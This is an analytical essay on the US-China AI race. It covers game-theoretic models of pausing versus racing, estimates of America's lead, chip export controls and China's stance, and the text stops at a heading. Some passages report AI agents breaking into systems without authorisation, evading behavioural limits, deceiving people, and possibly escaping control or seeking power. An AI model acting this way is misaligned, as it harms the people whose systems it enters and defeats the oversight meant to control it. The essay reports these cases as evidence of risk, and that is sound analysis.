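Many people who want a pause dislike the plan's limits on China. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, isn't one of them, since he agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how Beijing would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that America would still control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest by itself.

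The Decoder describes Amodei's alliance of democracies as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". The Toda Peace Institute objects that he borrows the nuclear comparison but leaves out the institutions of the nuclear age. Through those institutions, Washington negotiated limits with its enemy, Moscow, and the two eventually let in each other's inspectors.

Mowshowitz supports export controls, but in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he argues that an aggressively adversarial view of China makes a good outcome less likely. He also thinks Anthropic makes its competitors race faster by staying at the front. Amodei's "race to the top" means showing that careful practices are possible so that other companies copy them, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

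He would reject the charge that he leaves out diplomacy, since talks with China are his third step and he welcomed the incident hotline that the two governments agreed to in September. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race is the dangerous situation. That is plausible, because a lab with a long lead can spend an extra month on testing and stay ahead, which is much harder when two labs are only a few weeks apart.

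The argument works only if the leader uses its lead to be careful, and Congress may not require that. Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Hawks in both parties support limits on China's access to chips, but the pacing clause is an optional power in one draft bill with one Republican sponsor. If Congress passed the controls and dropped the pacing clause, Beijing would have more reason to race and American labs would have no duty to slow down.

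## When slowing down alone makes sense: a worked model

An American slowdown might make a catastrophe less likely, but it would have drawbacks if China kept racing. Whether slowing down is worthwhile depends on the size of each effect. Nobody knows how large they are, but game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which ones matter most.

### The game

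Suppose the United States and China each choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or to slow. In a catastrophe, such as a loss of control, each country loses 100. Otherwise, a country that races alone gains 10, a country that slows alone loses 20, and both get 0 if they make the same choice. The chance of catastrophe is *p* if both race, *p*/2 if only one does, and *p*/10 if both slow. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

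To compare two choices, multiply each possible result by its probability and add the products. Say China races. If America races too, it can expect −100*p*. If America slows, the chance of catastrophe halves, but America loses 20 whenever there is no catastrophe:

−100(*p*/2) − 20(1 − *p*/2) = −20 − 40*p*

That is better than −100*p* only if 60*p* is more than 20, so slowing down while a rival races makes sense only when *p* is above one third.

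Now say China slows. If America slows too, it can expect −10*p*. If it races, it can expect:

−100(*p*/2) + 10(1 − *p*/2) = 10 − 55*p*

Slowing down is better if 45*p* is more than 10, that is, if *p* is above about 22 percent. The table gives America's expected result at three levels of danger.

| *p* | China races, US races | China races, US slows | China slows, US races | China slows, US slows |
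|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10 | −24 | +4.5 | −1 |
| 25% | −25 | −30 | −3.75 | −2.5 |
| 40% | −40 | −36 | −12 | −4 |

Below 22 percent the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get −10 in the top row, although both would get −1 if both slowed. An agreement to slow down needs enforcement here, because each side gains by breaking it.

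Between 22 and 33 percent, it is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each country wants to do whatever the other does. Both prefer to slow down together, and neither gains by cheating, but each will race if it doubts the other will slow down.

Above one third, slowing is always best. America should then slow even if China races, and not as a favour to anyone.

### When one racer is enough

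The assumption that a lone racer is only half as dangerous as two strengthens the case for slowing down alone. It is reasonable if each country's project carries a separate risk, or if a country racing alone is under less pressure to cut corners. But if the danger is a single system that escapes control and spreads everywhere, one reckless project could be enough to build it, which makes the assumption less reasonable.

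Suppose the chance of catastrophe is *p* whenever either country races. If China races and America slows, America can expect −100*p* − 20(1 − *p*). At any *p* below 100 percent, this is worse than the −100*p* it can expect if it races too, because the danger is the same and America also comes second.

If China slows, however, racing gives America 10 − 110*p* and slowing gives it −10*p*. Slowing is better once *p* is above 10 percent, less than half the earlier threshold. Racing alone would bring back the whole danger, so America has less to gain by breaking an agreement to slow down.

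The hawk and the advocate of a mutual slowdown can therefore both be right. When *p* is 25 percent, slowing alone takes America from −25 to −40, while slowing together takes it to −2.5.

America's choice would still depend on how likely it thinks China is to slow. At 25 percent, slowing leaves America 15 better off if China slows and 15 worse off if China races, so America should slow if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same. Someone who thinks a world led by the Chinese Communist Party would be as bad as a catastrophe might put the loss from coming second at 100 instead of 20. America would then have to be about 83 percent sure that China would slow.

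But the cost of coming second doesn't affect the 10 percent threshold. If both sides are slowing down, a country deciding whether to cheat compares only the prize for racing alone with the added danger. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with a similar model. Fear of Chinese dominance is a good reason to insist on inspections, but not to reject a deal that inspectors could verify.

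### What other models find

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), written for RAND by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, presents a more careful version of this game. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. Whoever builds AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If one country accelerates alone, its rival's chance of winning falls from one half to *x*. As in the simpler game, one racer is enough to create the catastrophic risk, which the model represents as a shared cost *c* that both countries bear.

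A country that accelerates against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*, the shared loss. If winning is worth 50 more than losing and accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, the gain is 10. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 10 and an assurance game if *c* is above 10. Neither country wants to hold back alone in either game.

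Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma" for similar reasons. They argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous, because it could lead to great-power war or loss of control.

Those conclusions depend on the catastrophe hitting everyone. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of an AI race, disaster strikes only the participants who skip safety. If the catastrophe in the two-country game hit only the countries that raced, slowing down alone would make sense for America once *p* was above about 17 percent, because only China would then bear the risk. That assumption might fit a factory accident or a failed weapon, but not an AI that escapes onto the internet.

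*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two countries in which one can start ahead. It assumes that a country that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the two countries are level, the loser gets nothing, and both know fairly well what building superintelligence takes. The paper's formulas then imply that a country should pause if its rival also pauses, provided a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If its rival races, the country should pause only if a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good.

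A lead changes this a great deal. Suppose one country would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. If it paused while its rival raced, it would still win about 62 percent of the time, so it should pause once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The country behind would keep racing against a paused leader until that ratio reached about 3.6. Between those two ratios, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it, which is what hawks expect of China.

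Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and they call the careful option a moratorium. But a country that "pauses" in their model can still win the race, so their result supports a careful slowdown by the leader more strongly than a halt.

Tan (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, a catastrophe would hurt both countries equally, so the harm cancels out when he compares deploying AGI first with deploying it second. However terrible the catastrophe, each country still deploys as soon as being first looks better than being second, even if it expects to end up worse off than if neither had deployed.

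The same cancellation makes slowing alone pointless when one racer is enough. But Tan assumes the rival will race and never gives the two countries the option of both holding back. He has a strong argument against relying on fear alone to stop a race already under way, though it doesn't show that an enforceable agreement would fail. He also suggests some remedies himself, such as making the winner share the prize.

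Tan also describes a "saviour premium". Suppose America thinks its own AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and China's has an 80 percent chance. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, that belief adds 10 to the value of winning the race. The more a country fears a catastrophe, the larger the premium. If China also thinks its own AI is safer, both countries speed up for the sake of safety.

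In all these models, a country can only guess at its rival's choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country can also change that choice, because racing convinces the rival that it must race too. They decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, a case they consider unrealistic.

The two-country game gives a threshold for their argument, assuming that one racer is enough, that *p* is 25 percent, and that China will certainly race if America does. Slowing first is then a good bet if it has more than a 40 percent chance of getting China to slow down too. Geoffrey Irving's plan, in which a lab stops and then resumes if nobody follows, would lower that threshold by limiting the loss from slowing down alone.

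### More racers and better information

The best-known model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams of differing skill compete. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The team with the highest value of skill minus precautions wins, and its precautions alone determine the chance of disaster.

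In one case, each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, the formulas give a disaster risk of zero with two teams and 60 percent with five. Each of five teams has a smaller chance of winning, so it gives up less by taking risks that matter only if it wins.

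More surprisingly, information raises the risk. With two teams, the risk rises from zero to 33 percent if each knows its own skill, and to 42 percent if each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions.

This is awkward for people who want more openness between rivals, because outside evaluators and international inspectors might reveal how close the race is. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, so they can use information only to decide how hard to race. Countries with an agreement also need information to check whether the other side is keeping it. Inspectors could help most by confirming that a country had obeyed a limit on training without revealing how good its models were.

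When everyone's skill is public, the leader's precautions depend on its lead divided by the hostility between the teams, so doubling the lead or halving the hostility allows twice the precautions. That supports Amodei's plan to lengthen America's lead and use it to work on safety. It also supports the critics who worry that chip controls will make Beijing more hostile, since a longer lead could allow no extra precautions if hostility grew just as fast.

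### What the models leave out

A two-country game treats the United States and China as one player each, but both have several competing frontier labs. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a pause. Governments aren't single players either, since a president who faces an election within four years may choose differently from someone weighing the country's interests over decades.

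Countries also choose more than once whether to race or slow down. When Abraham and colleagues let the choice repeat until somebody builds AGI, cooperation can last if each side threatens to race permanently once the other cheats. The threat works only if each side can see the other cheating and both still have a lot to lose from future rounds. An agreement therefore gets harder to keep as AGI approaches if the prize for winning outweighs the danger.

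That complicates an otherwise sensible idea about timing. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, describes a "surgical pause", in which the leader waits until just before AI becomes dangerous, then pauses and uses its lead for safety research. Researchers would have the most useful models to study at that point. If China were two years behind, the ideal pause would last just under two years. But perhaps nobody would know when the right moment to pause had come or how long the lead was, and a rival may be most tempted to race at that moment.

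The two-country game also changes if America has a lead it can use to slow down. While the lead lasts, slowing alone doesn't bring the loss of 20. If one country racing is half as dangerous as two, America then does better by slowing alone at any level of danger. If one is as dangerous as two, slowing alone makes no difference to America's outcome, unless the safety research also makes the first powerful system safer.

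Most of the proposals made in 2026 also don't fit a simple choice between racing and slowing. Amodei wants progress to be slightly slower but still fast, and Congress could require testing without limiting training. Roussel and colleagues suspect that such a middle option would sometimes be best, though only in a narrow range of circumstances. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that risks that build up along the way could also create conditions for cooperation.

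### Which numbers the camps dispute

Each camp would change different numbers in the model. The table starts from the game in which one racer is enough and changes one assumption at a time. Slowing down alone is not the better choice in any row.

| Change | Who might make it | Slowing together pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10% |
| Slowing alone costs 100, not 20 | Hawks who think a lost lead never comes back | 10% |
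| Racing alone gains 50, not 10 | Hawks who think AI will decide who holds power | 36% |
| Slowing together costs each side 5 | People who want AI's benefits soon | 15% |
| Slowing together removes half the danger, not nine-tenths | Critics who think a pause mostly delays the danger | 17% |
| A catastrophe costs 20, not 100 | People who expect costly accidents, not extinction | 36% |

The hawks' most effective argument against a mutual slowdown is therefore the size of the prize. If Chris Brose of Anduril is right that a lead in AI keeps growing, a country that broke an agreement and got away with it might gain far more than 10. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would lower that number because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. They argue that rivals can steal or distil its models, or sabotage or attack its data centres. They add that an AI that improves very fast may escape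 its owner's control, in which case the owner would gain nothing.

Free-market writers have reason to dispute the assumption that slowing does no harm if everyone does it, since patients would wait longer for new medicines and companies for better tools. *Pause For Thought* puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, but it also gives a century without advanced AI a better than even chance of ending in ruin or steep decline, perhaps because of engineered diseases. It still favours short, well-designed pauses.

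The same post reports AI researcher Nora Belrose's objection that a pause could make things worse. Chips would keep improving while companies stopped training, so AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended, giving researchers less time to find and fix problems. Mutual slowdowns that never stop training would largely avoid this.

On the left, Sanders would add losses that the game leaves out. If fast AI puts millions of people out of work without causing a catastrophe, two countries that race get less than 0. That makes slowing down together more attractive, but not necessarily slowing down alone, because competition from China could destroy the same jobs.

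Amodei's proposals can be read as an attempt to change the model's numbers rather than guess them. Chip controls and better security would reduce the loss from slowing alone, and more safety research would reduce *p*.

### How large is the danger?

The largest disagreement is about *p*. Trump puts it at or near zero, and he has grouped the fear of an AI takeover with climate change, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). If he is right, any slowdown is a waste. But he also boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which suggests he sees some danger in what the labs build.

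Mike Johnson's dismissal was milder. Phillips reports him saying, "You're not all going to be dead in 10 years." Most people who worry about AI would agree that he is probably right. But even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough to make a mutual slowdown achievable if a single racer is enough to cause the catastrophe.

Several company heads have given odds in that range or refused to rule them out. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Musk have each put the chance at 10 percent or more. Altman has said it is "not zero", and Hassabis has called it "probably non-negligible".

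In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) reports that David Sacks blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the alarm. The company heads may well have something to gain from alarm. But Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who plays down the risks, sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, and Trump has tied his reputation to the AI boom. We can't settle the argument by pointing to motives, since everyone in it has one.

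The lab heads' odds are still guesses, and their most specific warning is about a disaster smaller than extinction. Amodei thought the swarm of agents he warned of in September could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a terrible accident, but a country might accept some risk of it to avoid coming second to China.

The incidents companies disclosed in 2026 are firmer evidence than anyone's stated odds. AI agents broke into systems without authorisation, got around limits on their behaviour, and deceived people. None of this came close to a catastrophe, and people eventually noticed and stopped it. The incidents are good evidence that developers don't fully control their models, but much weaker evidence about whether a more capable model would do something irreversible.

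Such incidents should still raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe a little. Someone who began at 5 percent, and who thinks such incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, should now be at about 9.5 percent. A good reason not to begin at zero is that the incidents then couldn't change the estimate at all.

Researchers were divided even before the incidents. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The typical estimate for extinction was about 5 percent. Respondents weren't asked what would happen if two countries raced as fast as they could, so the figures are only a rough guide to *p*. Still, they make it very hard to defend calling the risk a "hoax". The typical estimate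 is also well below the one third that would justify slowing alone in the more favourable version of the game.

Tan predicts that disasters short of extinction won't slow a race, because the prize for winning stays the same. The summer's incidents are a partial exception. Amodei cited the July attack by OpenAI's agents when he asked for a slowdown, and Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". But the accord that Trump and the companies signed two weeks later did not limit the pace of AI development.

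## How far ahead the United States is, and the dispute over selling chips

The size of America's lead determines how long it could slow down and still stay ahead. Estimates of that lead in 2026 range from a few weeks to about a year, mainly because people measure different things.

### Months between models

Researchers can measure the United States' lead over China in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. The forward-looking gap is how long China will take to match today's best American model. The second is only a forecast, but it matters more for a pause because it is how long the United States could stand still before China caught up.

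Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the backward-looking gap. It combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates how hard each test is and how capable each AI model is, so success on a hard test counts for more. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the top-scoring model was always American.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model that seemed to have nearly caught up with American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compared them on Epoch's index and on another from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Business Today (2026) had reported in April that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded the gap had "effectively closed".

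| Measure | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, average | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch index, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7 percent in score |
| Forecast of when China matches Claude Mythos Preview | Counted from April 2026 | About 11 months |

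Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of the weight in its index to short coding problems and agentic tasks, and Kimi K3 is good at both. Epoch also tests advanced mathematics, where Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Stanford's 2.7 percent is a difference in score, and even a small difference can take months to close.

Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and its Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. None of the 35 covered hacking, biology or chemistry, the abilities that worry governments most, so the results don't show how the two models compare in those areas.

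Epoch's index is probably the best guide to the overall gap, because it depends less on one kind of task. But Kimi K3's score on it was preliminary, and American labs have released newer models since July. A lead of roughly four to eight months is a reasonable reading of the public evidence. It also fits the lag of "several months or more" that Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, described to a House committee in April.

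### Models the public can't test

Benchmarks don't cover models that companies haven't released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. Counting from February would lengthen the 11-month forecast to more than 12 months. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 looked so close partly because American labs were holding back their best models while the law on releasing them was uncertain. American labs also do more safety testing before a release, which could hide another month of their lead.

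Outsiders know even less about the models that Chinese labs hold back, but the true lead is probably longer than the public one.

### Chips, electricity and people

The American lead in compute looks much larger than the lead in models. In a 2025 survey of big AI computing clusters, Epoch researchers found that about 75 percent of the computing power was in the United States and 15 percent in China. These shares are rough, because the survey covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total and Chinese companies have reasons to hide their clusters.

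China also makes far fewer advanced chips. Nvidia sells millions a year, while a Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, could produce at most 200,000 that year. Some private analysts thought Huawei could produce several times that many.

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds capacity much faster. If it had enough chips, it could probably power them more easily than the United States could.

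MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 47 percent of the world's top AI researchers had a first degree from China and 18 percent from the United States. But 42 percent worked in the United States and only 28 percent in China. These figures are old, and the Chinese share had been rising quickly.

Whether the United States leads China in adoption depends on the measure. Microsoft estimated that in late 2025 about 28 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI, compared with 16 percent of Chinese. It extrapolated from use of its own products, a method that may work poorly for China. China is well ahead in factories, where it installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

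JPMorganChase says the U.S. government is concentrating on the most capable models, while the Chinese government is concentrating on using AI at scale. Chan goes further and says Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence at all. If he is right, China could gain most of the economic power that hawks worry about without building the best model, and slowing frontier training would matter less to the contest than hawks think.

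### How long a slowdown could last

Suppose America leads China by *L* months, and America develops AI at speed *s* and China at speed *c*, where 1 is the normal pace of progress. China then closes *c* − *s* months of the gap every month, so it catches up after *L*/(*c* − *s*) months.

With a six-month lead and China at normal speed, an American pause (*s* = 0) could last six months before China caught up. If American labs slowed to half speed, China would catch up in 6/(1 − 0.5), or 12 months. The table shows how many months each kind of slowdown could last if one assumption changed. The changes in China's speed are invented.

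| What changes | Pause | Half speed | Three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Held-back models make the real lead 9 months | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| Distillation makes China 50% faster | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Smuggled chips make China 25% faster | 4.8 | 8 | 12 |
| Spies steal a model that halves the lead | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Spies steal the best model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tighter controls make China 25% slower | 8 | 24 | No parity |

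The distillation row slightly underestimates how long a pause could last, because a lab can't surpass a model just by copying it. If America's best public model were two months behind its best private one, distillation would help China close only the first four months of the gap, and a pause could last about 4.7 months instead of 4.

In the worst case, China would steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and so have the model itself. But China would still need chips to run it. As scaling01 points out, a country with a million of the newest chips can run more copies, and run them faster, than one with older hardware. China would therefore have an equally good model but get less work from it.

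If China keeps its normal pace, a six-month lead lets American labs delay their progress by six months before China catches up. They could pause for six months or work at half speed for a year, and the delay would be the same. That falls short of the one or two extra years that Dario Amodei wants for safety research. But if chip controls slowed China by a quarter, American labs could work at half speed for two years before China caught up, a delay of one year.

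On scaling01's trend line, Chinese models reach the level of Mythos Preview around March 7, 2027, with a likely range from late December to mid-June. If American labs had stopped at that level on the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, they could have waited a little under eight months before China caught up, with a range of five to eleven months. This assumes that Chinese labs would have kept their pace without new American models to copy, and that progress is steady. If better models make research faster, as Chris Brose of Anduril expects, China would speed up as it caught up and reach parity sooner.

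### The case for selling chips to China

In January 2026 the Trump administration published a rule that lets Nvidia apply to sell China its H200 chip, while keeping a ban on the more powerful Blackwell generation. Under the arrangement Trump had announced a month earlier, the government would take 25 percent of the revenue. Allowing these sales seems odd if a lead of a few months is so valuable, because the chips could erase it.

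David Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang defend selling chips to China as a way to win the race. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs for its software, so switching to another company's chips means redoing much of that work. Sacks and Huang argue that Washington keeps some leverage over Chinese labs if they build on American technology. If it cuts them off, the argument goes, they have to buy from Huawei, which can then spend the money on better chips and sell those around the world.

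Huang says a ban would surrender the world's largest semiconductor market to Chinese products that can already do much of what Nvidia's do, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026). China brought Nvidia about $17 billion in revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and that money can help pay for the next generation of American chips.

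The dependence argument works only if China is willing to depend on American chips. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that Beijing appeared to be rejecting the H200 because it wanted its own chip industry. He seems to have been right. In the second quarter of 2026, less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from H200 sales in China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Sales that small neither make China dependent on America nor give it much compute. They could still grow, because the administration has approved huge sales to Chinese companies, according to Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026).

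### The case against selling

Hawks in both parties reply that compute is America's clearest advantage and the one China would find hardest to match on its own. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican, thinks advanced chips power a race whose winner "will determine the future of global military superiority". Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, says export policy shouldn't depend on talks that include technology executives.

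Opponents of the sales also worry about the Chinese military getting the chips. The New York Times found that the military had been openly seeking Nvidia's chips since 2019, as Talking Points Memo notes. Nvidia says the military hasn't bought any, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls the concern overblown.

China was funding a domestic chip industry long before the United States restricted AI chip exports, and it would probably continue whatever Nvidia sold. If so, China would buy American chips only until Huawei could replace them.

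The two sides seem to disagree about how long the race will last. If the next two or three years will decide who leads in AI, Huawei's market share in 2035 hardly matters, and selling chips to China is hard to defend. If the race lasts several decades, keeping customers away from Huawei could matter more than a temporary chip shortage in China. Sellers who call the race urgent and decisive therefore weaken their own case for selling.

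### What export controls have achieved

The Biden administration first restricted AI chip sales to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed weaker chips that fell just under the limits. DeepSeek legally used one of these, the H800, to train the model behind its January 2025 breakthrough.

The best evidence that export controls hurt Chinese labs comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. Still, Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier, which is the best evidence against the controls. The controls could still be slowing them, since nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers could buy any chips they wanted.

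Some buyers also get around the rules. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped divert AI technology to China. The company denies wrongdoing. Nash reports that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms while investigators look into whether companies unlawfully rerouted chips. Chinese developers can also rent chips in foreign data centres without any hardware entering China.

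### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, so lawmakers try to attach other measures to it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying effort that removed a chip measure called the GAIN AI Act from the bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

Its supporters did better in 2026. In July, senators agreed to put three chip bills into a package of amendments to their version of the defence bill. The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), but that vote was on the whole military budget, so it is weak evidence of members' views on chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 42 to 0 vote in March to approve a version of the chip-tracking bill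 is better evidence.

Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three bills before he led a hearing with Huang.

House Republicans published the final text on December 8, with all three included:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act, led by Banks and Warren, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more power over exports of less advanced ones.
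- The Chip Security Act, led in the Senate by the Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, would make companies track where their advanced chips are and report diversions.
- The MATCH Act, led by the Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts with Chuck Schumer among its sponsors, would press allies to stop selling China certain chip-making machines.

The final bill is softer in places than the original proposals. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), as Senator Jim Banks introduced it in April, would have cancelled every existing licence to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese companies and blocked new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. In July, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presented the measure as writing Trump's own restrictions into law. Under that version, H200 sales could continue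 if Commerce certified to Congress that they wouldn't reduce American supply or allow unauthorised remote access.

Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act, according to Chris McGuire, a former Biden official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). It would still block exports of several important tools that China can buy now. The Dutch government had objected to the original version on behalf of ASML, which makes some of these tools. McGuire also says the defence bill would require a licence for remote access to AI chips, which would cover the rented data centres.

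Tracking is the most disputed technical point. In one method, a chip answers signals from a computer in a known place. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the delay shows the farthest away the chip could be. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, though not in writing, that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

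Congress has divided less by party on chips than on most AI questions. The main opposition to the chip measures came from industry groups whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, though not from Anthropic. Talking Points Memo suggested in November that the measures might have enough support to override a veto. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, was less sure that his party would hold firm if Trump pressed it. By December 9 the House was preparing to vote on the defence bill, and Trump could stop its chip provisions only by vetoing the whole bill.

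### Is the China argument selective?

Schumer accuses Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Critics see a double standard, because the administration refuses to slow American labs for fear of China while approving sales that could speed up Chinese ones. The parity formula supports their argument in principle. A sale that made China a quarter faster would use up a six-month lead in 24 months, as would a law that made American labs a quarter slower.

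Those who allowed the sales can fairly reply that they are limited. They have kept the Blackwell ban, China has bought few H200s, and Biden also let Nvidia sell some chips there. A White House spokesman told Roll Call that Trump runs "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". If H200 sales make China 1 percent faster, they harm America far less than a serious US slowdown would. That defence gets weaker with every large order China places. It also conflicts with the claim that sales will make China dependent on American chips, because China would have to buy a lot of them to become dependent.

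The industry groups use the China argument to oppose tighter limits on sales to China, warning that such limits would give competitors AI supremacy. But the charge of selectivity doesn't apply to Banks or Cotton, who want to beat China and have tried to stop Nvidia from supplying it, even when that put them at odds with a Republican White House.

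## Whether China would slow down, and whether anyone could check

National-security hawks assume that China would keep going if America slowed down. China's leaders often say that AI must stay under human control, but they haven't publicly offered to develop frontier models more slowly. A mutual slowdown would require them to make that offer and let Americans check that they had slowed down.

### What China has said and done

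In October 2023 Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that includes keeping AI under human control and testing it according to its risk. It also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", an obvious complaint about American export controls. Two weeks later China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which more than two dozen governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

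Chinese officials have since described the danger in more detail. In 2024 a national standards committee warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he asked for early-warning and emergency-response systems. At the same meeting he called for self-reliance in advanced chips and software.

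Some of China's most prominent computer scientists go further and warn that humans could irreversibly lose control of AI. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, made that warning with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). At a meeting in Beijing that year, Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, which is close to the "speed limit" Dario Amodei wants.

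China's AI companies sound less cautious. DeepSeek's founder has said his goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. The government's industrial targets are mostly about using AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and 90 percent by 2030. A limit on training the next frontier model would interfere with that plan much less than a limit on using current models.

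Beijing presents itself abroad as the country that shares AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how China courts other countries with open-source models. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, thinks America's focus on catastrophic risk in talks with China is counterproductive, because it lets Beijing offer other nations a more positive vision while spreading a "more dangerous AI safety culture". That warning is fair, but it concerns diplomacy with third countries and leaves open whether Beijing would keep an agreement.

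Hawks are right not to treat any of this as a promise, because a country that is behind loses nothing by praising restraint. But Xi also raised the risks in a closed party meeting about domestic policy, where his remarks were probably not meant to influence Americans. The evidence suggests that Chinese leaders take loss of control seriously enough to discuss it, but gives little reason to think they would accept a slowdown that left America permanently ahead.

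### Three summits in 2026

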